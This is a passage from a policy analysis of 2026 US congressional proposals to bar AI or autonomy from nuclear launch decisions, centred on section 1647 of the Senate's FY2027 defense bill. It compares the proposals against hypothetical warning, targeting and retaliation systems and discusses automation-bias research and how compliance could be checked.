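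When the House bill appeared, Axios called the annual defense bill the most likely place for any limits on military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already put a nuclear launch ban in its version in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee drew mainly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and partly on one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

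## The nuclear launch ban in the Senate's defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027

The ban that the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted in June 2026 has a better chance of becoming law than the stand-alone bills because it is part of the annual defense bill. It is one line in section 1647 of S. 4784, which the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, reported to the Senate on June 15. In early December, House and Senate negotiators were close to a final defense bill but had not published it, so it was not yet known whether that bill included the ban.

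### What the clause prohibits

Section 1647 of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would add a new section 4577 to Title 10 of the U.S. Code. It would bar the secretary of defense from using "autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The same subsection would also ban using them to monitor or target people in the United States without legal authority, and would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

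That last phrase lets the Pentagon use an autonomous weapon as long as people exercise enough judgment over it. The nuclear clause has no such qualification, so a launch decided by a machine would be unlawful even if an officer supervised it.

The Senate bill's provision is a direct prohibition, like the nuclear clauses in the bills of Slotkin, Gillibrand and Schiff, and unlike section 1638 of the 2025 act. The committee banned only "use", so the Pentagon could still pay for research on a system that makes launch decisions, and could probably build one.

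The committee's ban is wider than the three senators' clauses in one respect, because it covers "autonomy" as well as AI. Both use the same 2020 definition of AI, which may leave out a launch trigger that follows fixed rules. The committee's definition of autonomy easily covers such a trigger, because it includes a capability that "enables a particular action of a system to be automatic" or lets the system govern itself within set limits.

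The ban is narrower than Slotkin's in another respect. Her bill would keep AI out of the "execution" of a launch, while the committee's ban covers only the "decision to initiate" one. Once the president had decided, the Pentagon could let software draft the order, send it, and perhaps launch the missiles without violating the ban. The statement of policy in section 1638 would still call for human action at that stage, but would not require it.

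The committee may have chosen the word "decision" because a ban on any "autonomy" in the execution of a launch could have made the existing arsenal illegal. Much of what happens after officers turn their keys is already automatic, including the missile's ignition sequence and the fuze that detonates the warhead.

It is less clear how much of the AI use leading up to the decision the ban covers. The secretary may not use AI "for" the decision, and that word, read broadly, would cover software that assesses a missile warning or recommends a strike. The committee gives this reading some support by defining a related term, "decision to engage", as a determination "by a human official with weapons release authority". If a decision is always made by a person, then using AI "for" a decision could mean using it to help that person.

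The narrower interpretation, under which the ban covers only a machine that makes the decision itself, is more likely to prevail. Elsewhere in the section, the committee refers to AI capabilities that "support" a decision to engage, but it did not use that word in the nuclear clause. The section also opens with a policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable". A committee with that aim is unlikely to have removed AI from the analysis that informs the president without explaining why.

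The ban also names only the secretary of defense, who has no formal role in deciding to use nuclear weapons. In practice, it would prevent the Defense Department from installing a system that decided in the president's place, but it would not stop a president from asking an AI model from outside the department whether to retaliate.

### Exceptions and duration

The ban begins with the words "Except as may be provided in another statute". The section doesn't let the president or the secretary waive the ban, so an exception would require an act of Congress. Congress can always override its own laws, but courts are reluctant to conclude that a vague new law has repealed an older one. The opening words make an exception easier, because a sentence in a later defense bill could authorize one without amending or mentioning the ban.

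Section 1647 also exempts ten kinds of system from its general policy and its main oversight rules. They include mines, unarmed platforms, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, a category that probably includes warning software. The exemption applies only to subsections (a) to (c), so it does not affect the nuclear ban in subsection (e). The committee avoided the problem that similar exceptions cause in Schiff's bill.

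Subsection (j) limits "the requirements of this section" to lethal autonomous weapon systems and to AI capabilities used in "lethal targeting engagements". If the nuclear launch ban is one of those requirements, it would not apply to a command-center trigger that follows fixed rules. Such a trigger is not AI, and the Pentagon could argue that it is not a weapon system either, since it only sends an order. Subsection (j) would then undo most of what the committee gained by adding "autonomy" to the ban.

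There are good arguments against that interpretation. The committee titled subsection (b) "Requirement" and subsection (e) "Prohibitions", which suggests that it saw them as different things. The ban on unlawful domestic monitoring would also lose most of its purpose if it applied only to systems that take part in lethal targeting. Negotiators could end the dispute by adding a few words to say that subsection (j) does not limit the prohibitions.

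They may well find other things to fix. The committee refers in one place to exemptions in subsection (c) when they are in subsection (d). It also doesn't define "artificial intelligence capability" in this section, although it defines the term three sections later for a different purpose. These slips make it more likely that the problem with subsection (j) is also an accident.

Under subsection (k), which covers emergencies, nothing in the section should be interpreted as preventing the "lawful use" of military capabilities. This does not weaken the nuclear ban, because a use that the ban forbids is not lawful. But the subsection also protects the "rapid development and deployment" of AI-reliant capabilities during a "national security crisis", a conflict or a war, which is when a president would be deciding whether to launch. The best argument that this protection leaves the ban intact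 is that the ban restricts only use, not development or deployment. A Pentagon lawyer could still cite the protection to justify putting an automatic launch system into service during a war.

The same subsection describes the whole section as "temporary in nature", to last until the technologies "mature to the point of requiring less direct oversight". But the committee set no end date and gave no official the power to declare the technologies mature, so the ban would stay in force until Congress repealed it. The committee seems to have expected the ban to last for years, because it required annual reports on the section until January 2037.

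The description does affect the reasoning behind the ban. It suits drone oversight, because drones might need less supervision as they become more reliable. But Lieu and Slotkin's office had argued that people should keep the launch decision even if machines became good at it. If the committee's ban becomes law, a future opponent could quote Congress's description to argue that better technology has made the ban unnecessary.

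### Oversight and enforcement

The rest of section 1647 is mostly about autonomous weapons in general. It would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including senior review before the Pentagon develops or fields a system, and add more detailed requirements for testing and for operators' ability to intervene. These rules would do little to regulate nuclear warning, because the limit in subsection (j) would probably exclude software that judges whether an incoming missile is real but takes no part in targeting anyone.

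Some of the rules could help Congress check whether the Pentagon was obeying the ban. The annual report must cover "the administration of this section", which includes the prohibitions. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of incidents involving autonomous weapons and military AI, including near misses and cases where a system selected a target its commander did not intend. It would have to give operators a way to report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal. Section 1638 has no comparable rules. But the committee set no penalty for breaking the nuclear ban, and an annual report would be of little use if a system had already made a launch decision.

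More generally, this administration might not accept the restriction. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, the administration responded to some provisions of the 2026 defense act by denying that Congress had the authority to limit its power, and refused to follow others. The article argues that Congress cannot legally force a disobedient executive to comply and has to rely on its control of spending, oversight hearings and, as a last resort, impeachment. The article advocates stronger oversight, and none of its examples involves nuclear command. A launch ban would also require little change from an administration that says it already keeps a human in the loop.

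### Where the wording came from

The committee took most of its language on autonomous weapons from a bill that Senators Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware introduced on June 8. Reed is the senior Democrat on the committee, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defense spending bill. The committee finished its work on June 10, so Reed and Coons had probably been negotiating the text with the Republicans for some time and introduced the bill to put their names to it.

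The committee also used substantial parts of the bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, both Democrats. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" appears in section 1647 as a design standard for autonomous weapons, but not in the nuclear clause. The committee defines the phrase as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the situation, intervene where the system's design allows, and ensure that the use of force is legal.

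The Arms Control Association, which traced the text to these two bills, does not say which one supplied the nuclear ban. Slotkin's bill may also have been a source. Its three prohibitions cover the same subjects as the committee's, and she had expected the base text to include her proposals. If the committee started from her nuclear clause, it replaced "execution" with "decision" and added a reference to autonomy.

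According to the association, the Republican majority accepted the Coons-Reed text into the base text of the defense bill. Supporters of the ban therefore did not need to win a separate vote on it, and opponents would have needed an amendment to remove it. This was a considerably larger concession than the Republican-controlled House committee had made in 2024, when it accepted a declaration of policy.

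The Republicans also accepted the requirement that autonomous weapons allow human supervision and intervention. But the package also included much that supporters of military AI would favor, including the policy of maximizing its use. The association judges that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, and that the protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those the other Democratic senators proposed.

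The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons. Planners could therefore use AI to choose targets for the president's strike options, as long as a person decided whether to launch. Section 1634 of the committee's bill would require large AI contractors to report acute national security risks to the Pentagon within 72 hours, the same deadline as in Gillibrand's bill.

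The committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) lists the nine opponents, all Democrats: Gillibrand, Slotkin, Kelly, Richard Blumenthal, Mazie Hirono, Tim Kaine, Elizabeth Warren, Gary Peters and Tammy Duckworth. Reed was not among them. Several of the nine had sponsored limits on military AI. The center gives no reasons for the votes, and a vote on a bill this large is not evidence of what a senator thinks of one clause.

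Even specialists seem to have paid little attention to the launch ban. The center's selection of the bill's nuclear provisions covers missile numbers, spare parts and two new theater-range weapons, but not section 1647.

### The House bill and the blocked Senate bill

The House was considering its own defense bill, H.R. 8800, at the same time. Its Armed Services Committee approved the bill on June 4 after heated debates about the war with Iran and other matters, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The full House passed it 216 to 212 on July 22. Democrats voted overwhelmingly against it because they objected to the war, Lee reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026).

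House Republicans made the bill harder to pass in the Senate by arranging to attach the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter voter identification rules nationwide. President Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act. Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes for it.

Senate Democrats blocked S. 4784 in mid-July, also because of the war, and the bill had not moved again when Congress left for the midterm elections at the end of September. As a result, no senator, including Gillibrand, had a chance to tighten or remove the nuclear ban through a floor amendment.

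The ban's prospects in the negotiations depend partly on whether the House bill, H.R. 8800, has a similar clause. If it does, negotiators only need to settle the wording. If not, Senate negotiators have to persuade their House counterparts to accept a ban that House members have not voted on. Negotiators could also keep the ban but weaken it, as they did with the House provision in 2024, for instance by changing "may not" to "should not".

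Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the White House and federal agencies typically lobby for final changes while the two chambers reconcile their bills. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia, with White House support, got negotiators to remove a measure that would have given American customers priority for advanced AI chips.

The administration would find it awkward to oppose the nuclear ban, given its own commitment of May 2026. It would have more reason to resist the other rules in Section 1647, because writing much of Directive 3000.09 into law would limit the update that Under Secretary Emil Michael wants. The section would also make his office responsible for reviewing autonomous weapons. If negotiators settled a dispute over those rules by dropping the whole section, the nuclear ban would be lost too, even if nobody had opposed it.

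### The negotiations after the midterms

In the elections on November 3, Democrats won control of both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Republicans kept control for the last weeks of the old Congress, which had not yet finished the defense bill or agreed on defense spending.

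In mid-November the House and Senate still had not agreed on a text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the future of the defense bill as "uncertain and politically complicated". It named total defense spending as the hardest issue, closely followed by how Congress should respond to the prospect of renewed military action against Iran. Either issue, though unrelated to AI, could keep the bill and its launch ban from becoming law.

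Kaine, one of the nine senators who had voted against the bill in committee, expected the defense bill and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. He said the size of the requested budget increase had tied the two more closely than usual. That put pressure on the timetable, because government funding was due to run out on December 11. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* noted that few working days remained for both bills.

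The negotiators went ahead although the Senate had never passed its bill. In November more than three dozen industry associations asked the leaders of the defense committees to drop the Senate version's section 815, which could restrict share buybacks by defense companies, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. So lobbyists were treating the committee's text as the Senate's position. That text also includes the nuclear ban, section 1647, which was presumably under negotiation too.

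In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the final act. The best-documented bargaining over AI, however, was about exports. By early December House and Senate leaders had approved adding three bills to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland reported that they might release the whole package within days. Her article does not mention the nuclear ban. The text was still not public by December 4.

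Talks on government funding were moving toward a stopgap that would last until late March, with Democrats seeking to bar money for offensive operations against Iran, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. A stopgap would not give the defense bill more time, because S. 4784 and H.R. 8800 both lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

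If no final act had passed by then, the sponsors of the nuclear ban would have to start again with a new bill. They would be in a stronger position than in 2026, because Democrats would control both armed services committees and could write the first draft. They could restore Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting or remove the doubt about subsection (j). But 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end debate on a bill, so a stronger ban would still need some Republican votes in the Senate. It would also need President Trump's signature, unless enough Republicans in both chambers joined Democrats to reach the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

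## What each text would forbid and what it would leave open

The pledge, the enacted policy and the bills differ in their definitions and in whom they bind, so the table below compares them by applying each to the same hypothetical uses of software. It covers the 2022 pledge, the 2023 bill by Lieu and Markey, section 1638, Slotkin's bill, Gillibrand's bill, and the nuclear clause in section 1647 of the Senate committee's defense bill. None of the uses describes a known US program.

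- **Warning model:** A machine-learning model classifies satellite and radar signals as an attack or a false alarm, and officers pass the result up the chain.
- **Options model:** A model ranks the president's strike options, and the STRATCOM commander presents the ranking to him.
- **Target model:** A model draws up lists of nuclear targets in peacetime, and planners approve the lists.
- **Automatic retaliation:** A system launches missiles at preset targets if an attack has killed the national leadership. In one version it follows rules that engineers wrote, such as launching when sensors register nuclear explosions and every command post has been silent for an hour. In the other, a machine-learning model judges whether the leaders are dead.
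- **Order software:** Machine-learning software replaces the officers who check that a launch order is genuine. It then sends the order to crews, who still turn their keys.
- **Rapid approval:** A model recommends a launch, and the president approves it with only seconds to check.

"Allowed" means only that the text itself does not prohibit the use. For the pledge and section 1638, "forbidden" means contrary to policy, because neither makes anything illegal.

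| Use | 2022 pledge | 2023 bill | Section 1638 | Slotkin bill | Gillibrand bill | Senate committee clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning model | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Options model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Target model | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Automatic retaliation, fixed rules | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
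| Automatic retaliation, machine learning | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Order software | Forbidden | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Rapid approval | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear |

### Warnings, options and target lists

The warning model is a hard case for the pledge because computers already filter satellite signals without a person approving each step. But judging whether an attack is real is the warning team's main job. If officers only forwarded the model's output, they would send the report without taking part in that judgment. Whether that breaks the pledge depends on whether the critical "action" is the judgment or the report.

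The 2023 bill does not cover the warning model, because software that interprets signals is not a weapons system. The target model comes closer to being covered. The bill's printed text bans using an autonomous weapons system "to select or engage targets", so selecting targets alone would be a violation. But the bill counts a system as autonomous only if it can both select and engage targets, and a planning computer cannot engage them. The ban would apply only if lawyers treated the computer and the missiles as a single weapons system. They might, because the word "select" otherwise adds little to the bill, but that reading would stretch the ordinary meaning of "weapons system".

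Senator Gillibrand's text would avoid this problem by banning AI from selecting nuclear targets, whatever the type of system. Her office calls the ban "an absolute prohibition". A model that draws up the whole target list is selecting the targets, even if a planner signs the list afterwards.

The Pentagon could reply by citing section 4 of her bill, which in the U.S. Senate text sets a policy that AI "may support analysis, prioritization, recommendations" and other decision support, as long as it does not replace accountable human judgment. Planners could call the list a recommendation. That argument is plausible for a model that ranks sites planners have already gathered, but weak for one that delivers a finished list. A specific ban also normally prevails over a general policy. The options model is easier to defend because people chose the targets in each option beforehand and the model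 only ranks the options.

The limits in Gillibrand's bill also do not prevent the department from using AI for force protection to "identify, assess, or warn of" a specific, credible threat to its personnel or installations. A missile heading for an air base fits that description, though one heading for a city might not. The bill would allow the warning model even without this exception, because identifying an incoming missile is neither selecting a target nor executing a launch.

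The Senate committee's clause bars using AI "for the decision to initiate" a launch. A model that warns of attack has other purposes, such as alerting missile defenses and getting aircraft off the ground, so the Pentagon could credibly deny that it was "for" that decision. A model that ranks options for nuclear strikes has almost no other purpose. It is still more likely that the clause covers only a machine that decides by itself, but that narrow reading would be hardest to defend for the model that ranks strikes.

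### Automatic retaliation

Both versions of automatic retaliation would violate the pledge because missiles would launch without a person taking part. It is less certain whether the bills would forbid either version, partly because of how they define artificial intelligence.

Slotkin and Gillibrand use the 2020 definition of AI, which may not cover a fixed-rule trigger, because such a trigger only compares sensor readings with thresholds and has no options to formulate besides launching. Section 1638 does not define AI, so it is also unclear whether that section covers such a trigger.

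The machine-learning version clearly counts as AI and would carry out the launch itself, which both senators' bills forbid. It would also violate section 1638's policy of requiring positive human actions, although the Pentagon could argue that a "principle" permits an exception if the president is dead.

Gillibrand's definitions weaken her separate ban on autonomous weapons as a safeguard against the fixed-rule version. She defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, and she lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions it may automate. A system that launches at preset targets could fit that description. The bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the ban if the secretary certifies that they meet certain conditions, including that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. That condition is a better safeguard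 here than the definition, because a secretary would struggle to certify that commanders can exercise such judgment over a system built for use after they are dead.

The 2023 bill has the same weakness without the certification. It takes its definition from Directive 3000.09, which also treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected its targets, even if the weapon controls when it fires. A system that retaliates automatically against preset targets might therefore not count as an "autonomous weapons system", although automatic retaliation is what the bill's title most obviously describes. The sponsors listed control over the "time" of use as part of meaningful human control, but that test applies only to systems that count as autonomous. Supporters of a broader reading could argue that planners who chose the targets years earlier are not the weapon's "operators". The result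 is uncertain for both versions, because the definition does not depend on the technique.

The Senate committee covered fixed rules by adding "autonomy", which it defines to include automatic actions. But a president could argue that he made "the decision to initiate" in advance, when he approved the conditions, and that the machine only carried it out. This argument is strongest for fixed rules, because he could have read every one of them, and much weaker for machine learning, where nobody wrote the test that the model applies and the model itself determines whether it is time to launch. The committee could reply that adding "autonomy" to a ban on launch decisions achieves little if an automatic trigger counts as a human decision.

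Subsection (j) is the other source of doubt, because it limits the section's "requirements" to certain targeting systems. In the text reproduced by Bill Sponsor, it covers AI that supports a "decision to engage", which the committee defines as a determination by a human official. If subsection (j) also limited the nuclear ban, the ban could cover software that helped a person decide but not a machine that launched without a human decision. The committee is very unlikely to have wanted that, which is a further reason to read the ban as independent of subsection (j).

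Section 1653 of the committee's bill might restrict fixed-rule triggers, because it does not depend on the definition of AI and subsection (j) does not limit it. It would give the secretary 180 days to issue regulations under which every decision to approve, start or stop using force can be traced to a human commander or operator. A launch by a fixed-rule trigger would be hard to attribute to a living person. But the Pentagon could attribute it to the president who approved the trigger, so the section does not settle whether a person may make the decision years in advance.

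Congress could close this gap with a short amendment that forbids any launch unless a person with lawful authority orders it after the event that prompts the launch. That rule would cover both versions without having to define AI or autonomy.

### Launching and deciding to launch

The Senate committee's clause bans AI in the "decision to initiate" a launch, so it allows the order software, which acts after the president has decided. A ban on AI in the "execution" of a launch would forbid that software.

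Whether the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills would ban software that checks and sends the president's launch order depends on when "the execution of launching" begins. The ban would cover that software if execution begins when the president gives the order, but not if it begins when crews turn their keys. The phrase "launching or detonating" in both bills favors the later starting point because both are physical acts. The opposing argument is that a launch order has no purpose other than launching, and that the senators would not have written "execution" if they had meant only ignition.

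The committee's choice matters most if the software accepts a forged or garbled order and crews launch weapons in response. That launch would not violate the ban, because the Pentagon would have used AI only to check a message, not to decide whether to launch. Of the six texts, only section 1638 mentions this check, and it states only that AI "should not compromise" it. If tests showed that the software caught more forgeries than officers did, the Pentagon could claim to have strengthened the check.

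The pledge more clearly rules out this software, because authenticating an order is plainly critical to executing it and the software would remove the people who do so. A model that only chose the fastest route for relaying messages would probably be consistent with the pledge, since existing networks already route messages automatically.

The committee's clause bans a narrower use of AI than Slotkin's bill does, but news reports have blurred this distinction. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described the clause as essentially a ban on using AI or autonomous technology "to launch nuclear weapons", which would be a fair summary of Slotkin's bill. The Arms Control Association quoted the clause's exact wording and called the ban categorical. The ban has no waiver, but it covers only one step.

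### Whether a ban reaches the president

The Slotkin and Gillibrand bills bind the Department of Defense, and the committee's clause binds the secretary. Although the president commands both, he could not lawfully order them to use a system that Congress had banned, and an officer could refuse such an order as illegal. But none of the three would stop the president or his aides from consulting a commercial AI model. The 2023 bill covers spending by any agency, but it would not prevent this either, because a chatbot is not a weapons system.

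Senator Slotkin's bill would stop the department from using AI to carry out a nuclear launch, but it does not name the person who must decide or limit what that person may rely on. Her office (2026) claimed that the bill ensures that the decision to launch "rests solely with the Commander-in-Chief, not machines", which describes her aim better than the bill's text.

A ban on automatic retaliation would restrict the president more directly than the other rules would. It would stop him from ordering in advance a strike that would launch automatically after his death. An administration could object that this intrudes on his powers as commander in chief, even if it accepted a ban on software that acts without his approval. Congress could answer that it is regulating equipment, over which it has clearer constitutional authority, and that the president could still leave instructions for a successor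 or a commander to carry out.

### Approval in a few seconds

The 2023 bill is the only one of the six texts that requires "meaningful human control", but it would not apply that standard to rapid approval. It covers only systems that can attack without further human intervention, so it would exclude a system that waits for the president's approval, even if that approval did not amount to meaningful control. Lieu's first amendment in June 2023 would have required meaningful human control for every nuclear launch, including those approved rapidly.

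Rapid human approval of a launch is also consistent with the pledge, because a person remains in the loop, and with section 1638, because the approval is a positive human action. Slotkin's bill allows it because a recommendation comes before any execution.

The policy in section 4 of Gillibrand's bill comes closest to addressing the problem of a president who has only seconds to accept or reject an AI's verdict. It states that AI "may not substitute for accountable human judgment" in decisions on the use of force, and a president in that position would arguably be approving the machine's judgment rather than exercising his own. For high-consequence systems, the bill also requires procedures for referring uncertain or anomalous outputs to other people, which would take more than seconds. But the Pentagon would first have to classify the system as high-consequence, and even then it could decide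 that such a procedure was not "appropriate to the application".

It is unclear how the committee's clause would apply here, for the same reason as with the options model. The president makes the decision, but the Pentagon has used AI to help him make it.

Control could be meaningful in at least two senses. A person has formal control if he has the authority to refuse and nothing happens without his consent. He has practical control if he has the time and information to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Formal control is easy to write into law and to satisfy. Whether it prevents a mistaken launch depends on how often the machine is wrong, and a simple calculation shows why the machine can be wrong more often than its accuracy suggests.

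### Why approval does not cure a bad warning

The numbers here are illustrative because the real error rates are secret. Suppose that one in every 100,000 suspicious sensor events comes from a real attack, and that a warning model detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1 percent of other events. By most standards, the model is very accurate.

Among 10 million events there would be 100 attacks, and the model would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms among the other 9,999,900 events. Only 99 of about 10,099 alarms would be real, or about 1 percent. In the form that statisticians use, known as Bayes' rule:

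P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

The result is so low because attacks are rare. Even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms when almost every event is harmless. An officer who knows only that the model is "99 percent accurate" could easily assume an alarm is 99 percent certain to be real.

Adding a person changes the result only if that person can tell real alarms from false ones. The table shows what would happen to those 10,099 alarms under different kinds of review.

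| Review of the model's alarms | Real alarms approved | False alarms approved | Share of approved alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves every alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Reviewer rejects 90% of false alarms and 5% of real ones | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Reviewer approves only if an independent sensor, as accurate as the model, also reports an attack | 98 | 10 | 91% |

A reviewer who approves every alarm satisfies a human-in-the-loop rule without stopping any false ones. Even a reviewer who catches nine in ten false alarms approves far more false alarms than real ones. A second source of evidence whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's would help most.

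That is why officers check satellite warnings against radar, although the president could be on the phone before radar confirms anything. Machine learning could also weaken the check if one model combined satellite and radar data into a single verdict, because officers would no longer have two independent reports to compare.

The example leaves out much of what warning officers do. They consider how many missiles appear on the screen, where they came from and whether an attack makes political sense. An attack would also be more likely during a crisis. If one event in 100 came from an attack, about 91 percent of the same model's alarms would be real. But nobody would know the true rate, and military activity during a crisis could cause more false alarms. The calculation shows that requiring approval, without requiring time or separate evidence, does little to improve a poor warning. It does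 not show that most actual warnings are false.

### Evidence on deference to machines

A reviewer who approves everything is an extreme case of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Psychologists have long studied milder forms of it. The opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good, is called algorithm aversion.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn looked for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft. They gave an initial answer, received advice from what they were told was either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied whether they described the adviser as highly tested or untested.

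People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Deference also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and the description of the adviser's testing.

The finding matters for the bills because training is a common remedy for automation bias, and a short course might move officers from distrust to overconfidence. But the participants were members of the public identifying aircraft, and nothing depended on their answers. Nuclear warning crews train constantly and work in teams, so the study cannot show how often they would defer to a model.

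Colin Holbrook and colleagues used a task closer to a decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images and judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgment. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

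These participants were not soldiers either, and the researchers deliberately made the images hard to judge. People who are unsure of what they saw have good reason to consider a second opinion. But a president with a few minutes and no view of the raw data would also be unsure. Both experiments suggest that having a person involved is weak protection when that person cannot check the advice independently.

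The Senate committee seems to take the problem seriously for the armed forces in general. Section 1649 of its bill would order the Pentagon to study whether AI leads personnel to over-rely on it, lose confidence in their own judgment or forget essential skills. The research could include controlled experiments and simulations, with a first report due within a year of enactment and a longer study within three years. This would give Congress better evidence than either experiment offers, but the section does not require the Pentagon to include nuclear warning crews.

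Section 1653 goes further, requiring exercises that assess automation bias and test whether operators can question and override a system. But the requirement applies only to a "weapon system" with autonomous or AI functions, so it would probably not cover the warning model.

### Why the drafters left decision support open

None of the drafters published a detailed argument for exempting the software that informs a nuclear decision. Their texts do suggest several reasons.

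One reason not to ban all AI from the process is that lawmakers expected the software to help, as the list of benefits in section 1638, reproduced by AGORA, suggests. A faster warning model could also give the president more time. A total ban would give up those benefits and might leave the president less well informed.

Another is that they were mainly worried about machines making the choice. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office argues that some command decisions are "too consequential for machines to decide". If the problem is who decides, software that only advises is acceptable. Gillibrand took nearly the same position, allowing AI to support human judgment but not replace it.

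A broad ban on automation that informs the president could also make the present warning system illegal, because computers have filtered missile warnings for decades. A narrower ban would have to distinguish harmless filtering from software that in effect determines what the president believes. An alternative is to allow such software but regulate testing, training and the power to override it. Gillibrand's bill comes closest to this approach.

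These are reasonable grounds for not banning decision support, but weaker grounds for leaving it without any special rules, because a false warning can lead a president to order a launch that satisfies every human-control requirement. NOTUS's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* quotes a critic, González, who said it was "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. That is accurate for most of the software that would shape a president's decision, but too sweeping for nuclear target selection, where Gillibrand's bill would prohibit the use of AI outright.

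### Checking compliance in secret systems

A ban on a classified system can be enforced only if violations can be discovered. The 2023 bill and section 1638 provide no way to discover them, and the notices in Senator Slotkin's bill, summarized in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, concern only waivers for autonomous weapons. The bill's nuclear clause bars only use, so nobody would have to report a launch system under development, although Slotkin's office said that the safeguards would apply "across the full AI lifecycle", from development to monitoring after deployment.

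Gillibrand's bill would give Congress more information. Before the Pentagon first deployed a high-consequence kind of AI, it would have to send a notice describing the tests and safeguards and identifying the people accountable for the system. It would also have to brief the armed services committees every year. But the bill's definition of "operational deployment" excludes testing, training and experiments in a controlled environment, so the Pentagon could test and train with an automatic launch system for years without sending a notice.

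The Senate committee would assign much of the checking to the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, who would have to confirm that systems work as expected in realistic conditions. This has two weaknesses for nuclear command. The duty covers only systems subject to the section's general policy, which exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it probably would not cover warning and communications software. And according to the Arms Control Association, this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

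Section 1652 of the same bill might be more useful, although the committee wrote it mainly to manage security risks. It would require companies that sell the Pentagon products using AI to provide a detailed inventory of the models, data and hardware in them. For AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, the inventory would have to state what each one can "read, write, and execute". An auditor could use it to check whether a model in the command network could send a launch message or only display information. But the inventories would go to the Pentagon's chief AI office, and a committee would have to ask for them. Software the department wrote itself would not need an inventory.

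A rule requiring a positive human action is also much easier to check than a ban on using AI "for" a decision. Auditors could test the first without understanding the software, by running an exercise in which the crew does nothing. If the simulated launch went ahead, the system would have broken the rule. To test the ban, they would have to establish what the software was for and how much it influenced the president.

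Showing meaningful control would require evidence about people as well as machines. Auditors would need to know how long officers took to review each alarm in exercises, what other information they had, and how often they rejected false alarms. The logs in Gillibrand's bill could supply those figures if the Pentagon designated warning software as high-consequence. Exercises would also have to include errors deliberately added to the model's output, because otherwise a crew that approved everything would appear to make no mistakes.

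## Arguments over a statutory ban and why the bills stalled

Few people in this debate want a machine to launch nuclear weapons. The participants disagree about whether Congress needs to forbid it and what drawbacks a ban would have.

### The case for a statute

Supporters' main argument is that a law outlasts the administration that signs it. Emil Michael gave them a fresh example of how policy can change when he called for updating Directive 3000.09 at a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing on May 19, 2026. The Cipher Brief reports that he cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, and expected the policy to change more often than in the past. Although he was discussing systems such as autonomous mine hunters and space-based interceptors, and did not propose loosening the rule on nuclear launch, that rule is also policy rather than law.

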